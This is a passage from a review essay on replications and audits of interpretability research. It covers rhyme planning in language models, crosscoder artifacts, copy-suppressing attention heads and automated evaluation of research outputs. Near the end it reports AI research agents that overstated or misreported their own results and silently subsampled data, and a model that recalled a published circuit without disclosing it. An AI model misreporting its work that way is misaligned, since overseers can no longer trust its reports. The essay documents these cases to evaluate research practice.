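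A remainder picks out a coset, but a prime modulus has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate cosets*. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. With a modulus of 67, the wave's period is no longer a whole number, but the wave still takes similar values on numbers about six apart. Each frequency then narrows down the answer, and several together identify it. Their theory predicts that a number of frequencies proportional to log *n* is enough for a modulus of *n*, and the number that trained networks used grew roughly logarithmically.

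They regard clocks and pizzas as two implementations of this template, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. This complicates the comparison between permutations and addition modulo 53. The addition networks can't use exact cosets, but if they use approximate ones, they are a less clean null, and the intervention results might match because of something the two kinds of network share. The match is still a reason not to treat the interventions as support for the exact cancellations that Stander and colleagues describe.

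The template fits both clocks and pizzas partly because it leaves out how a network computes each clue, which is where the two differ. It may be enough for someone who wants to know what all these networks have in common, but it wouldn't help someone predict which sums a particular network will get wrong after losing one of its circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that networks don't learn the clock algorithm in practice. They downloaded one "clock" and one "pizza" network released by Zhong and colleagues, then examined the inputs to all neurons of the same frequency together. In both networks, these inputs formed the flat disc expected of a pizza, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. The clock network's neurons also fired most strongly when *a* and *b* were close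 together, a dependence on *a* − *b* that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza.

The pattern held in a comparison of hundreds of newly trained networks. The inputs that most activated each neuron had nearly the same distribution in networks with constant attention as in those with ordinary attention. A design that kept the two embeddings separate instead of adding them formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and the disc is a flattened projection of that torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock's geometry can't arise if every neuron receives the sum of one wave that depends on *a* and another that depends on *b*, and the phases of the two waves follow the same distribution.

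That proof relies on an assumption that holds approximately in trained networks. The shared disc is also hard to reconcile with an earlier result. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each network, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of *a* − *b*, while the clock network's didn't depend on *a* − *b*. Perhaps the small part of the variance outside the disc strongly affects the clock network's output. Something similar happened in the permutation network, where the ρ(*ab*) component made up only about 11% of the variance in the standard neurons' outputs, yet removing it destroyed performance. Deleting everything outside the disc from the clock network's neuron inputs would test this directly. If the pizza account is right, the network's accuracy should not fall or start to depend on *a* − *b*.

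## Replications on other models and with other tools

The teams that argued over algebra networks could all train the same kind of network and test it on every input. With language models, a second team often can't examine the original model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so outsiders can't reproduce a figure about their internals. They can only look for the same mechanism in a different model, usually with different tools. If they don't find it, the original claim may be wrong, the other model may lack the mechanism, or the tools may have missed it.

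### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end. It could also plan, selecting candidate rhymes before the line starts and choosing the other words to lead up to one of them.

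To find out which, they used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. This one replaced the computation of the MLP layers with 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

They then tried *steering*, which means adding or subtracting feature directions while the model runs. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and repeated this at each position in the text. The final word changed only when they steered at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

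The position test is good evidence of planning because, if the model were improvising, steering should not have worked only at the newline. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they describe their case studies as a biased sample of successes.

### The same curve in a different place

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested how far this result extends and split it into three claims:

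- *One effective position*: steering works at a single position and nowhere else.
- *The newline*: that position is the line break before the line, not the position just before the rhyme.
- *A stored plan*: features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

A single effective position is compatible with improvisation. Only the newline and the stored plan make the result evidence of planning.

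Jacopin used seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, across four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose fourth stopped after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin steered the model away from words that rhyme with "about" and towards "around", one position at a time.

Steering worked at only one position in each of the seven combinations. That position was the last token (a word, word-piece or line break) of the prompt in six of them, and the token before it in the seventh. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected rhyme. The effect was large enough to detect in 247 of them, and it always peaked at the last token. Steering at a newline had almost no effect.

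The plot therefore has the same shape as Anthropic's, a flat line with one spike, but the spike doesn't suggest planning because it comes at the end of the prompts, where the model is about to output the rhyme. Jacopin selected features whose directions raise the score of particular words, so adding one there can produce the word directly, whether or not the model planned anything. An earlier paper by Jacopin described similar plots as a replication of the Anthropic figure.

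Most of the spikes were also tiny. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, where its probability reached 0.48 and 0.85. In one of the others, steering multiplied the probability by 33,860, but it started so low that it reached only 0.009.

As a control, Jacopin injected ten random features in each of three combinations and measured the probability of the word that each feature most strongly promotes.

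| Model | Probability with the rhyme feature | Highest probability with a random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.0000036 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.85 | 0.0029 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.009 | 0.0023 |

In most draws, the random features also had their largest effect at the last token. Almost any direction has the most influence there, so the spike's position is weak evidence about rhyme. Its height does distinguish the rhyme features from random ones in Gemma and Llama, but in Qwen3 the margin is only fourfold, and Jacopin doesn't count it.

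### Steering before the line exists

To address the objection that a prompt ending just before the rhyme leaves nothing to plan, Jacopin cut the prompt at the newline before the fourth line, steered there, and had the models write the whole line. They wrote 8,640 lines in total across four combinations and four conditions.

Steering had a strong but brief effect. In one Gemma combination, the line began with the injected word "around" in 703 of 720 cases, compared with none without steering. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with "about".

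The scoring rule chosen in advance counted a line as redirected if it ended in the injected rhyme. By that rule, steering seemed to help slightly. But a line that started with "around" and later repeated it also counted as redirected, so Jacopin recounted under stricter rules.

| Lines out of 720 that end in the injected rhyme | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All such lines | 21 | 38 |
| Last word is not the injected word | 17 | 23 |
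| Injected word does not appear before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| Injected word appears nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

Under the two stricter rules in the lower half of the table, steering reduced the number of redirected rhymes. Jacopin chose these rules after seeing the data, so the recount is exploratory, but no version comes close to the 70% that Anthropic reported. The experiment could have detected redirection rates as low as 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the combination.

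Jacopin also used activation patching, which, unlike the tests above, doesn't depend on having found the right features. The poems in each pair were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied the newline's activations at every layer from one poem into the other, and Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line. It switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.12). The newline activations did differ between the two poems, so they carried some information about the preceding word, but Gemma made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

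### Why the original result survives

Jacopin thinks these results limit the Anthropic finding but don't refute it. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than these models and that its transcoder has between ten and two thousand times as many features. Planning may not occur in such small models.

Anthropic and Jacopin also searched for features differently. Anthropic started from the word "rabbit" and traced back to the features that had contributed to it, which can reveal a feature that stores a plan. Jacopin had no such tracing tool for the open transcoders and looked for features whose directions point towards rhyming words. That search favours features that output a word over features that prepare for it. Anthropic also suppressed active features, whereas Jacopin's were already inactive at the position where steering worked, so "suppressing"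 them removed nothing.

Patching avoids this problem, but Jacopin could run it on only one model, because Llama rarely rhymed on the required prompts. Patching also tests only the newline. A model writing the fourth line can still attend to the end of the third, so replacing the newline doesn't hide the original rhyme. The result is therefore compatible with either improvisation or a plan stored at another position.

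Some undocumented choices made the comparison harder. Lindsey and colleagues gave no numerical steering strength, and the best value in Jacopin's experiments ranged from 1 to 25. Replacing a single injected feature in one combination increased the effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Jacopin also found a mistake in the earlier analysis code. It read activations from the wrong point in the network, which made rhyme features appear active at the last token when their activations were exactly zero. The steering results didn't depend on that reading, so repeating the steering experiments would not have revealed the error.

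### Planning in other open models

Other teams have reported planning in open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the ends of lines for each of two rhymes, then added the difference between the averages while a model processed a new first line. After one such edit, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

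This conflicts with Jacopin's result less than it seems. Maar and colleagues steered at either the newline or the word before it and kept whichever worked better, and they report consistent effects at the word. That word sets the rhyme, so an improvising model would also use it. If the edit makes "wing" resemble a word ending in "-ight", the next line will end differently even if the rhyme didn't influence anything before the last word.

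The words in the middle of the line are better evidence. Maar and colleagues removed the last word from second lines that models had written, then had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words led up to it. Shared subject matter could explain some of this, because a line about nightfall makes "light" and "bright" likelier even without a rhyme to complete. But steering also changed the middle of the line when the first line's text stayed the same, which is harder to explain by improvisation.

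Jacopin reran the steering method on three of the 23 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%, while in Gemma 2 2B it rose by up to 20 points. The rerun isn't a close reproduction, because Jacopin used a fixed layer, whereas Maar and colleagues describe choosing the layer and position with the largest intended effect.

Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders to find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, and that the signal grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3 model Jacopin tested showed a larger spike than the next size up, but both effects were too small to change any text, so this hardly counts against the trend.

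The most informative comparison is *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which combined probes with activation patching on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of many sizes. In all three families, a probe at the newline could predict the coming rhyme, and did so better in larger models. But patching the newline had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the word that set the rhyme controlled the output up to about layer 30, and the newline controlled it after that. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of this transfer. In every other model, the word that set the rhyme continued to control the output.

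Ma and Rui's patching result makes sense of the disagreement between Jacopin and Maar and colleagues. If most models use the rhyme word throughout the line, steering at that word should work, but patching the newline should not. The result is harder to reconcile with the planning that Hanna and Ameisen report in Qwen3, unless that planning doesn't depend on the newline.

The result from Gemma-3-27B is the closest match to Anthropic's, since the newline influences the rhyme in both models. But the newline in Gemma might carry only the required sound, not a particular word such as "rabbit", so even this result doesn't replicate the finding that the model stores a planned word there.

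### A reasoning circuit that carried over

Another result from the Anthropic paper has replicated more convincingly. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first deriving that Dallas is in Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found intermediate features for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

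Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of a transcoder. They traced the answer back to 257 neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital".

The matching labels are weak evidence, because the team selected the neurons by hand and already knew which groups Anthropic had found. The interventions are stronger evidence. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, whereas a model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should have kept answering "Austin". Steering changed the top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state", though the team chose the steering strength separately for each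 group. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

Arora and colleagues changed both the model and the tool, so the agreement is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. The experiment supports the claim that language models answer such questions through an intermediate step, though it doesn't show that every detail of the circuit in Haiku is right.

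### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A tool's errors can affect every team that uses it. Developers usually train a *base model* on general text and then *fine-tune* it into a chat model. To see what fine-tuning changes, researchers can train a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder fitted to both models at once. Each feature has one activation value for a given text but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations.

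If a feature's base direction has length zero, the feature seems to be unique to the chat model. The usual score is

relative length = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / (larger of the two lengths))

A score near 1 marks a feature as chat-only, near 0 as base-only, and near 0.5 as shared. A histogram of the scores shows three clear peaks, and earlier researchers thought the features in the peak near 1 were concepts the model had learned in fine-tuning.

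*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features are also present in the base model. The misleading results come from the standard training penalty, known as L1, which grows with the lengths of both directions and can produce them in two ways.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak but real direction. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and is equally active whenever it appears. Giving it a base direction of length *x* lowers the squared error by 0.6*x* − *x*². If the penalty is 0.7*x*, it exceeds this reduction for every positive *x*, so training sets the base direction to zero. The feature then gets a score of 1 instead of the 0.85 that its true strengths would give.

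In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents the base model's version of a concept with other features. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty proportional to 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with one direction of length 1, together incur the same penalty, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

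Their test, *Latent Scaling*, takes a feature's chat direction and finds the multiple of it, β, that best fits each model's activations. They then compute

ratio = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows the cause of a false result. If the feature appears in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features have taken its place.

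On Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. Crosscoders that another team had trained independently with the same penalty had similar problems. A team could therefore have replicated the three-peaked histogram with its own training run and reached the same mistaken conclusion.

The fix is a different training method, BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise length. It keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, up to a fixed average number per text. Keeping a weak direction therefore adds no penalty, while splitting one concept into two features uses two activations instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test.

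Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's normal output. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features, the upper half by score closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the lower half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, higher-scoring features did not close more of the gap, but ranking the same features by Latent Scaling identified those with larger effects.

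Some chat-specific features are therefore real. One responds when a user states something false, another responds to questions about the model's own feelings, and several respond to different kinds of requests that the model refuses. The test can't establish whether fine-tuning created a concept or made an existing one respond to different text. It also doesn't show how complete the inventory is, because the part of the activations that neither crosscoder reconstructed contained much of the difference between the two models.

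### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

The interpretation of a figure can change even when the original model and code are available. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". In GPT-2 small, they found two attention heads that favoured the true answer. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from about 4% to 50%, because the heads lower the score of the word they attend to.

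Two teams at the University of Amsterdam, sharing one author, reproduced the main plots. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, had to fix the data first. The original paper stated that the models answered every prompt correctly without the false sentence, but this was true for only 5,179 of GPT-2's 10,000 prompts. The main results were the same after filtering.

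In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) also reran the experiments and added a control. When they boosted random heads in the same layers up to tenfold, GPT-2 mostly kept repeating the false word. The two heads clearly differ from random ones, but the control doesn't show what they do. In the original prompts, the word available for copying is always false, so a head that suppresses falsehoods would have the same effect as one that suppresses all copying.

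Campregher and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by making the first sentence true. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, boosting them should then do no harm. But true answers became steadily rarer as the researchers boosted the heads, falling below 90% in GPT-2 at a factor of five and below 70% at ten. General damage could account for some of the fall, but boosting random heads by the same factors had left copying largely intact. Suppression of copying in general is therefore the better explanation, and earlier work had already described one of the two heads that way.

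Some of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". When Campregher and colleagues boosted the heads tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Suppressing the false word may simply have left GPT-2 to copy the answer from the subject's name.

This also weakens the original claim that the model stores the fact at the position of the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues found a strong signal there for prompts about cars and electronics, where product names often include the manufacturer, but not for prompts about arts and entertainment. Their plots for Pythia, the other model in the study, did not differ significantly from the original ones, but they concluded that neither set supported the claim.

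Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time without any intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found no comparable small group of influential heads, and boosting the best candidates raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. So boosting particular heads is not a general way to make models more factual, though models may still suppress copying through a mechanism spread more widely across the network.

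### What should carry over between models

Whether a replication succeeds depends on which parts of a finding should be the same in another model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence. Components in different models may perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in the same way, or have similar geometry in the weights or activations. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 7 in one model need not match head 7 in another.

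Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the preceding word, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia model sizes. Such heads appeared at a similar time in every run, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the results don't establish that the heads use the preceding word in the same way.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows the indirect-object circuit through training in Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads changed roles during training. In the smallest model, one name mover head appeared after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped functioning as a name mover after 30 billion. The model could still do the task because other heads compensated.

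To see whether the algorithm had changed too, they measured how much each stage depended on the one before it. For example, they measured the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers as a share of the effect of all earlier heads. These shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed and were generally above 50% in both the small model and the larger ones.

The method is somewhat biased towards finding stability, because the team assigned a head to a role only if it behaved that way at the checkpoint being tested. But the shares could still have fallen if the model had switched to an algorithm in which those roles mattered less, so the result is reasonable evidence that an algorithm can persist while its components change. A replication that looked for the same heads would have missed that persistence.

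The Pythia results only partly match those from GPT-2. Heads that suppress copying worked against the right answer in GPT-2 but helped in Pythia, and the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. They and Trott studied only Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data, so their results can't show how much carries over to another model family. Models in the rhyme experiments differed in whether they relied on the newline, which gives some reason for caution.

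## Audits of papers: how often claims go beyond the evidence

Single cases, such as the heads that turned out to suppress copying in general, show that a claim can go beyond the evidence in its figure, but not how often this happens, partly because researchers choose which results to replicate and which replications to write up. Several studies from 2026 instead worked through batches of papers or research outputs, either scoring the text or rerunning the experiments.

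### Scoring the wording of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026, which contained 186 claims. Each claim received two scores on Pearl's ladder, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts. Probing scores 1, patching, ablation and steering score 2, and causal scrubbing or a proof of uniqueness scores 3. On the wording side, "is decodable from" scores 1 and "causally affects" scores 2, while "encodes", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" all score 3. Then

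gap = max(0, wording score − method score)

If a paper trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" tense, the gap is 2. One claim came from a conceptual analysis and had no method to score, so excluding it left 185 claims.

| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% | Wording matches the method |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% | Patching, reported as finding "the circuit" |
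| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% | Probing, reported as what the model "encodes" |

The wording went beyond what the method could support in 99 claims, or 53.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the overstatement. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%.

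Some of these gaps may only reflect how people name things, since "the circuit" can just mean "the circuit we found". When Joshi and colleagues counted 12 such claims as having no gap, the rate fell to 47.0%. They give 47 to 54% as the robust range.

That range looks too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original scoring with some human oversight, and seven language models then rescored every claim from the same codebook. The share of claims with a gap ran from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and it found 42% this time, working from a fixed prompt without the tools and oversight of the first round. Agreement on the wording score, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance. All seven models gave the same wording score to only about a third of the claims. Even an alpha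 of 0.56 may overstate how reliable the scores are, because the models were trained on much the same literature and could share its biases.

The sample isn't random either. Joshi and colleagues picked papers to cover the main types of method, without formal stratification, so the confidence interval doesn't apply to the field as a whole.

The meaning of the top score is also somewhat unclear. The codebook gives "encodes" a 3, but a checklist in the same paper files "X encodes Y" under association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore overclaims by two rungs under the codebook but not at all under the checklist. The codebook also gives a 3 to claims of uniqueness, such as "the circuit", and these account for most of the one-rung gaps. But Joshi and colleagues elsewhere treat such claims as a failure of identification rather than a mismatch of rungs, so a rung score measures the problem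 only indirectly.

Joshi and colleagues warn that strong wording can accompany strong evidence, and they ask readers not to cite the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One paper in the pilot got a gap score for describing its algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, although several groups had replicated the findings and the mathematical setting was constrained enough to support strong conclusions. The disputes over algebra networks are a reason for some caution about this example, since those figures had also been widely replicated.

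A false claim can also have a gap of zero. For example, the false claim that Network B holds the input bit in h2 but doesn't use it would have no gap, because a probe supported the first half and an ablation supported the second. A gap score therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many claims are wrong or untested.

### Stated assumptions in ten papers

Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions that would let their evidence identify a mechanism. They chose ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some in passing.

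Five of the ten papers used a validation score in place of an argument for identification. For example, a paper might report high faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why high faithfulness would single out that circuit. Three more did this with caveats. Only two papers, including the one on the patching illusion by Makelov and colleagues, clearly separated validation from identification, and both were mainly about how validation goes wrong.

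The field has no custom of writing such a section, so the count of zero doesn't show that the papers lack tests. A single coder scored all ten papers, and at least one entry seems harsh. The audit records no evidence of falsifiability for the indirect-object paper, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and found some. That search tested completeness, the first assumption that Lin and Liu list for activation patching.

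They then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders. Again no paper had a dedicated section on assumptions, and either 19 or 26 used a validation score as causal support, depending on how disagreements between the coders were resolved. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year. Abstracts rarely mention whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the result would probably have been 0 out of 30 whatever the full texts contained. The count of 19 or 26 has a similar weakness, because a paper can separate validation from identification in its main text without mentioning this in the abstract.

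Agreement between the coders was also low, with a Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.26 for disclosure and 0.43 for the use of validation scores. Lin and Liu think the disclosure figure strengthens their case, because it suggests that papers don't state their assumptions clearly enough for two readers to recognise them. An unclear coding rule would also lower agreement, and so would asking people to judge a paper by its abstract. The evidence about full texts still comes only from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu say they chose to support a position and not to estimate how common the problem is.

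### Evaluations that run the experiments again

Readers can't tell from a paper alone whether its code does what the text describes. *The Story is Not the Science* introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a research report, runs the accompanying code and fills in a pass-or-fail checklist. A research output passes if its conclusions fit its results, its code runs and reproduces the reported numbers, and its findings hold for a new model or new data.

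The team applied MechEvalAgent to 30 outputs. AI agents produced 20 of them, 10 by replicating known results and 10 by investigating open questions. The other 10 were repositories written by people. Three of the paper's authors also worked through the same checklists, with one person reviewing each output for an average of 2.2 hours. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of those and reported 51 others that the human reviewers had missed.

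The 51 extra issues vary in importance. Much of the disagreement between the system and the reviewers came from a check for redundant code, where the system flagged copied blocks that the reviewers accepted. Other issues were substantial. In one case, an AI agent had replicated a study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. MechEvalAgent followed the instructions to use the full dataset and got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the reviewer had noticed nothing wrong.

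The discrepancy was worth catching, and it counted as a failure even though the rerun made the circuit look better, with a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66. But the 0.66 comes from an AI agent's repository, so it isn't evidence about published papers. The correction also doesn't help confirm or rule out the mechanism, because a rival explanation that fits a correlation of 0.66 would usually fit 0.72 as well.

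Two other failures are closer to overclaiming, because the agents' claims contradicted their own results. An agent replicating the indirect-object circuit concluded that its results "strongly supported" the hypothesis, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit for unanswerable questions, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The team suspects that agents sometimes report what they remember from the literature, which would explain the first case.

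MechEvalAgent can catch a claim that conflicts with its own figure. But a claim could pass if it agrees with its figure, its code runs without errors and the result holds in a second model, even if nobody had considered another mechanism. *The Story is Not the Science* acknowledges that passing does not guarantee high quality.

*Mechanist* sets a harder task. Its system receives only the central claim of each of 16 interpretability papers, with no access to the paper or its code, and must design its own experiments to test the claim. This is closer to a new test than to a reproduction, because the system has no original figure to match.

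Three human experts scored the attempts on four aspects and gave the system 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis. For the analysis, the system should either reach the same conclusion as the original paper or plausibly explain the difference. An experiment that fails to support the claim can therefore score well. That is sensible for grading experimenters, but it means we can't tell from the scores how many of the 16 claims held up.

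In other evaluations, the goal is to reproduce the figure itself. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which isn't specific to interpretability, removes plots from 100 papers and asks an AI system to recreate them by running the experiments described. A judge then compares each new plot with the original. This is a reasonable way to train a system to carry out experiments, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a paper's interpretation of its plot is correct.

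### When the published explanation is the answer key

An evaluation can also skip the figure and test whether an AI system arrives at the published explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and then showed why it is unreliable. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran patching and other experiments on the components of six known circuits and described what each component does. A second model judged whether the descriptions matched those in the original papers, and the agent did fairly well.

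Claude could list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their roles without running any experiments. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, so the team might easily have missed this. To see how much the experiments mattered, the team mixed growing amounts of shuffled data into the results Claude received. Its accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed about 70%, then dropped sharply. Memory therefore can't fully explain its accuracy, but it may have made up for much of the missing evidence. A human team that has read the original paper has a milder version of the same problem.

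The answer key can also be wrong. Earlier work had labelled one head in a small Pythia model a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might behave more consistently on the task for which it got its label. But an agent that correctly rejected a doubtful label would lose marks under this kind of scoring.

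Their alternative doesn't need a known correct answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged, so heads that a paper groups together should be easier to swap with each other than with heads outside the group. The published groupings did better than random ones on all five tasks they tested. This test checks whether heads belong together, so a group can pass even if its label is wrong.

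### The rate that nobody has measured

None of these studies measures how often a reproduced figure leaves its claim untested, and no published estimate seems to exist. To get one, someone would have to take a fair sample of claims whose figures have been reproduced, list the plausible rival mechanisms for each, and check whether any published experiment would have come out differently if a rival were correct. The audits cover wording and disclosure, and the rerun studies cover the quality of experiments, so combining their percentages wouldn't produce this estimate.

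Joshi and colleagues came closest to collecting the data. For each claim, they searched citations, code repositories and forum posts for evidence that it had replicated fully, partly or not at all. Their analysis code includes tables relating replication to wording, but these are disabled and not reported in the paper. A successful replication in their data might also mean only that a second team got the same figure.

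A fair sample is hard to find. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would replicate AI safety research, notes that nobody had systematically reviewed and verified the field's empirical papers. Without such a review, any estimate of how often claims go beyond the evidence depends heavily on which claims happened to be rechecked.

Something similar is easier to measure where the right answer is known. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) had AI systems investigate artificial universes and scored their predictions separately from whether they had recovered the underlying mechanism. In the 20 trials with usable answers, the systems predicted well in ten, but recovered the mechanism in only four of those ten. In three other trials they recovered the mechanism without predicting reliably, and in seven they did neither. Only 23 of the 60 planned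 trials had been attempted, and the six in ten that predicted well without recovering the mechanism are not an estimate for interpretability. But the same design would work on networks with known circuits, such as those in InterpBench. Researchers could ask several teams to explain a network, collect the explanations whose figures reproduce, and count how many are wrong.

### Stating assumptions

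Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors would test each core assumption, analyze what happens if it fails, or state what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false. Lin and Liu model this proposal on econometrics, but concede that the custom did not end disputes about identification there.

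The third option for each assumption is weak because authors can satisfy it by describing an experiment without running it, though a second team could use the description to run it. For the indirect-object circuit, the list would have included the assumption that patching doesn't activate parallel paths, which is roughly where Makelov and colleagues later found a problem with patching subspaces.

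But authors can only list assumptions they have thought of. Stander and colleagues tested their coset account carefully, but they didn't run the same interventions on a network without cosets. A required section on assumptions might have prompted them to run that control, or it might have produced boilerplate, a risk Lin and Liu recognise. They suggest that reviewers learn to tell the difference, but reviewers would need to know the rival explanations to do so.

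### Checklists for claims

In the one-page checklist from Joshi and colleagues, authors state what they measured, which rung their method reaches, which rung their claim requires, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result applies. If the claim requires a higher rung than the method reaches, they add experiments or weaken the claim, for example by writing "correlates with" instead of "implements".

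The easiest way for a paper to pass the audit is to weaken the verb in its claim. This makes the paper more accurate, which matters to a reader deciding whether to rely on the result, but it leaves the mechanism as untested as before. If every paper did this, the gap rate would fall to zero without any new experiments. The line for alternative explanations seems more valuable than the comparison of rungs, because an entry such as "the probe may exploit token length, not the concept" gives a rival explanation and nearly specifies the control needed to test it.

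### Continuous review

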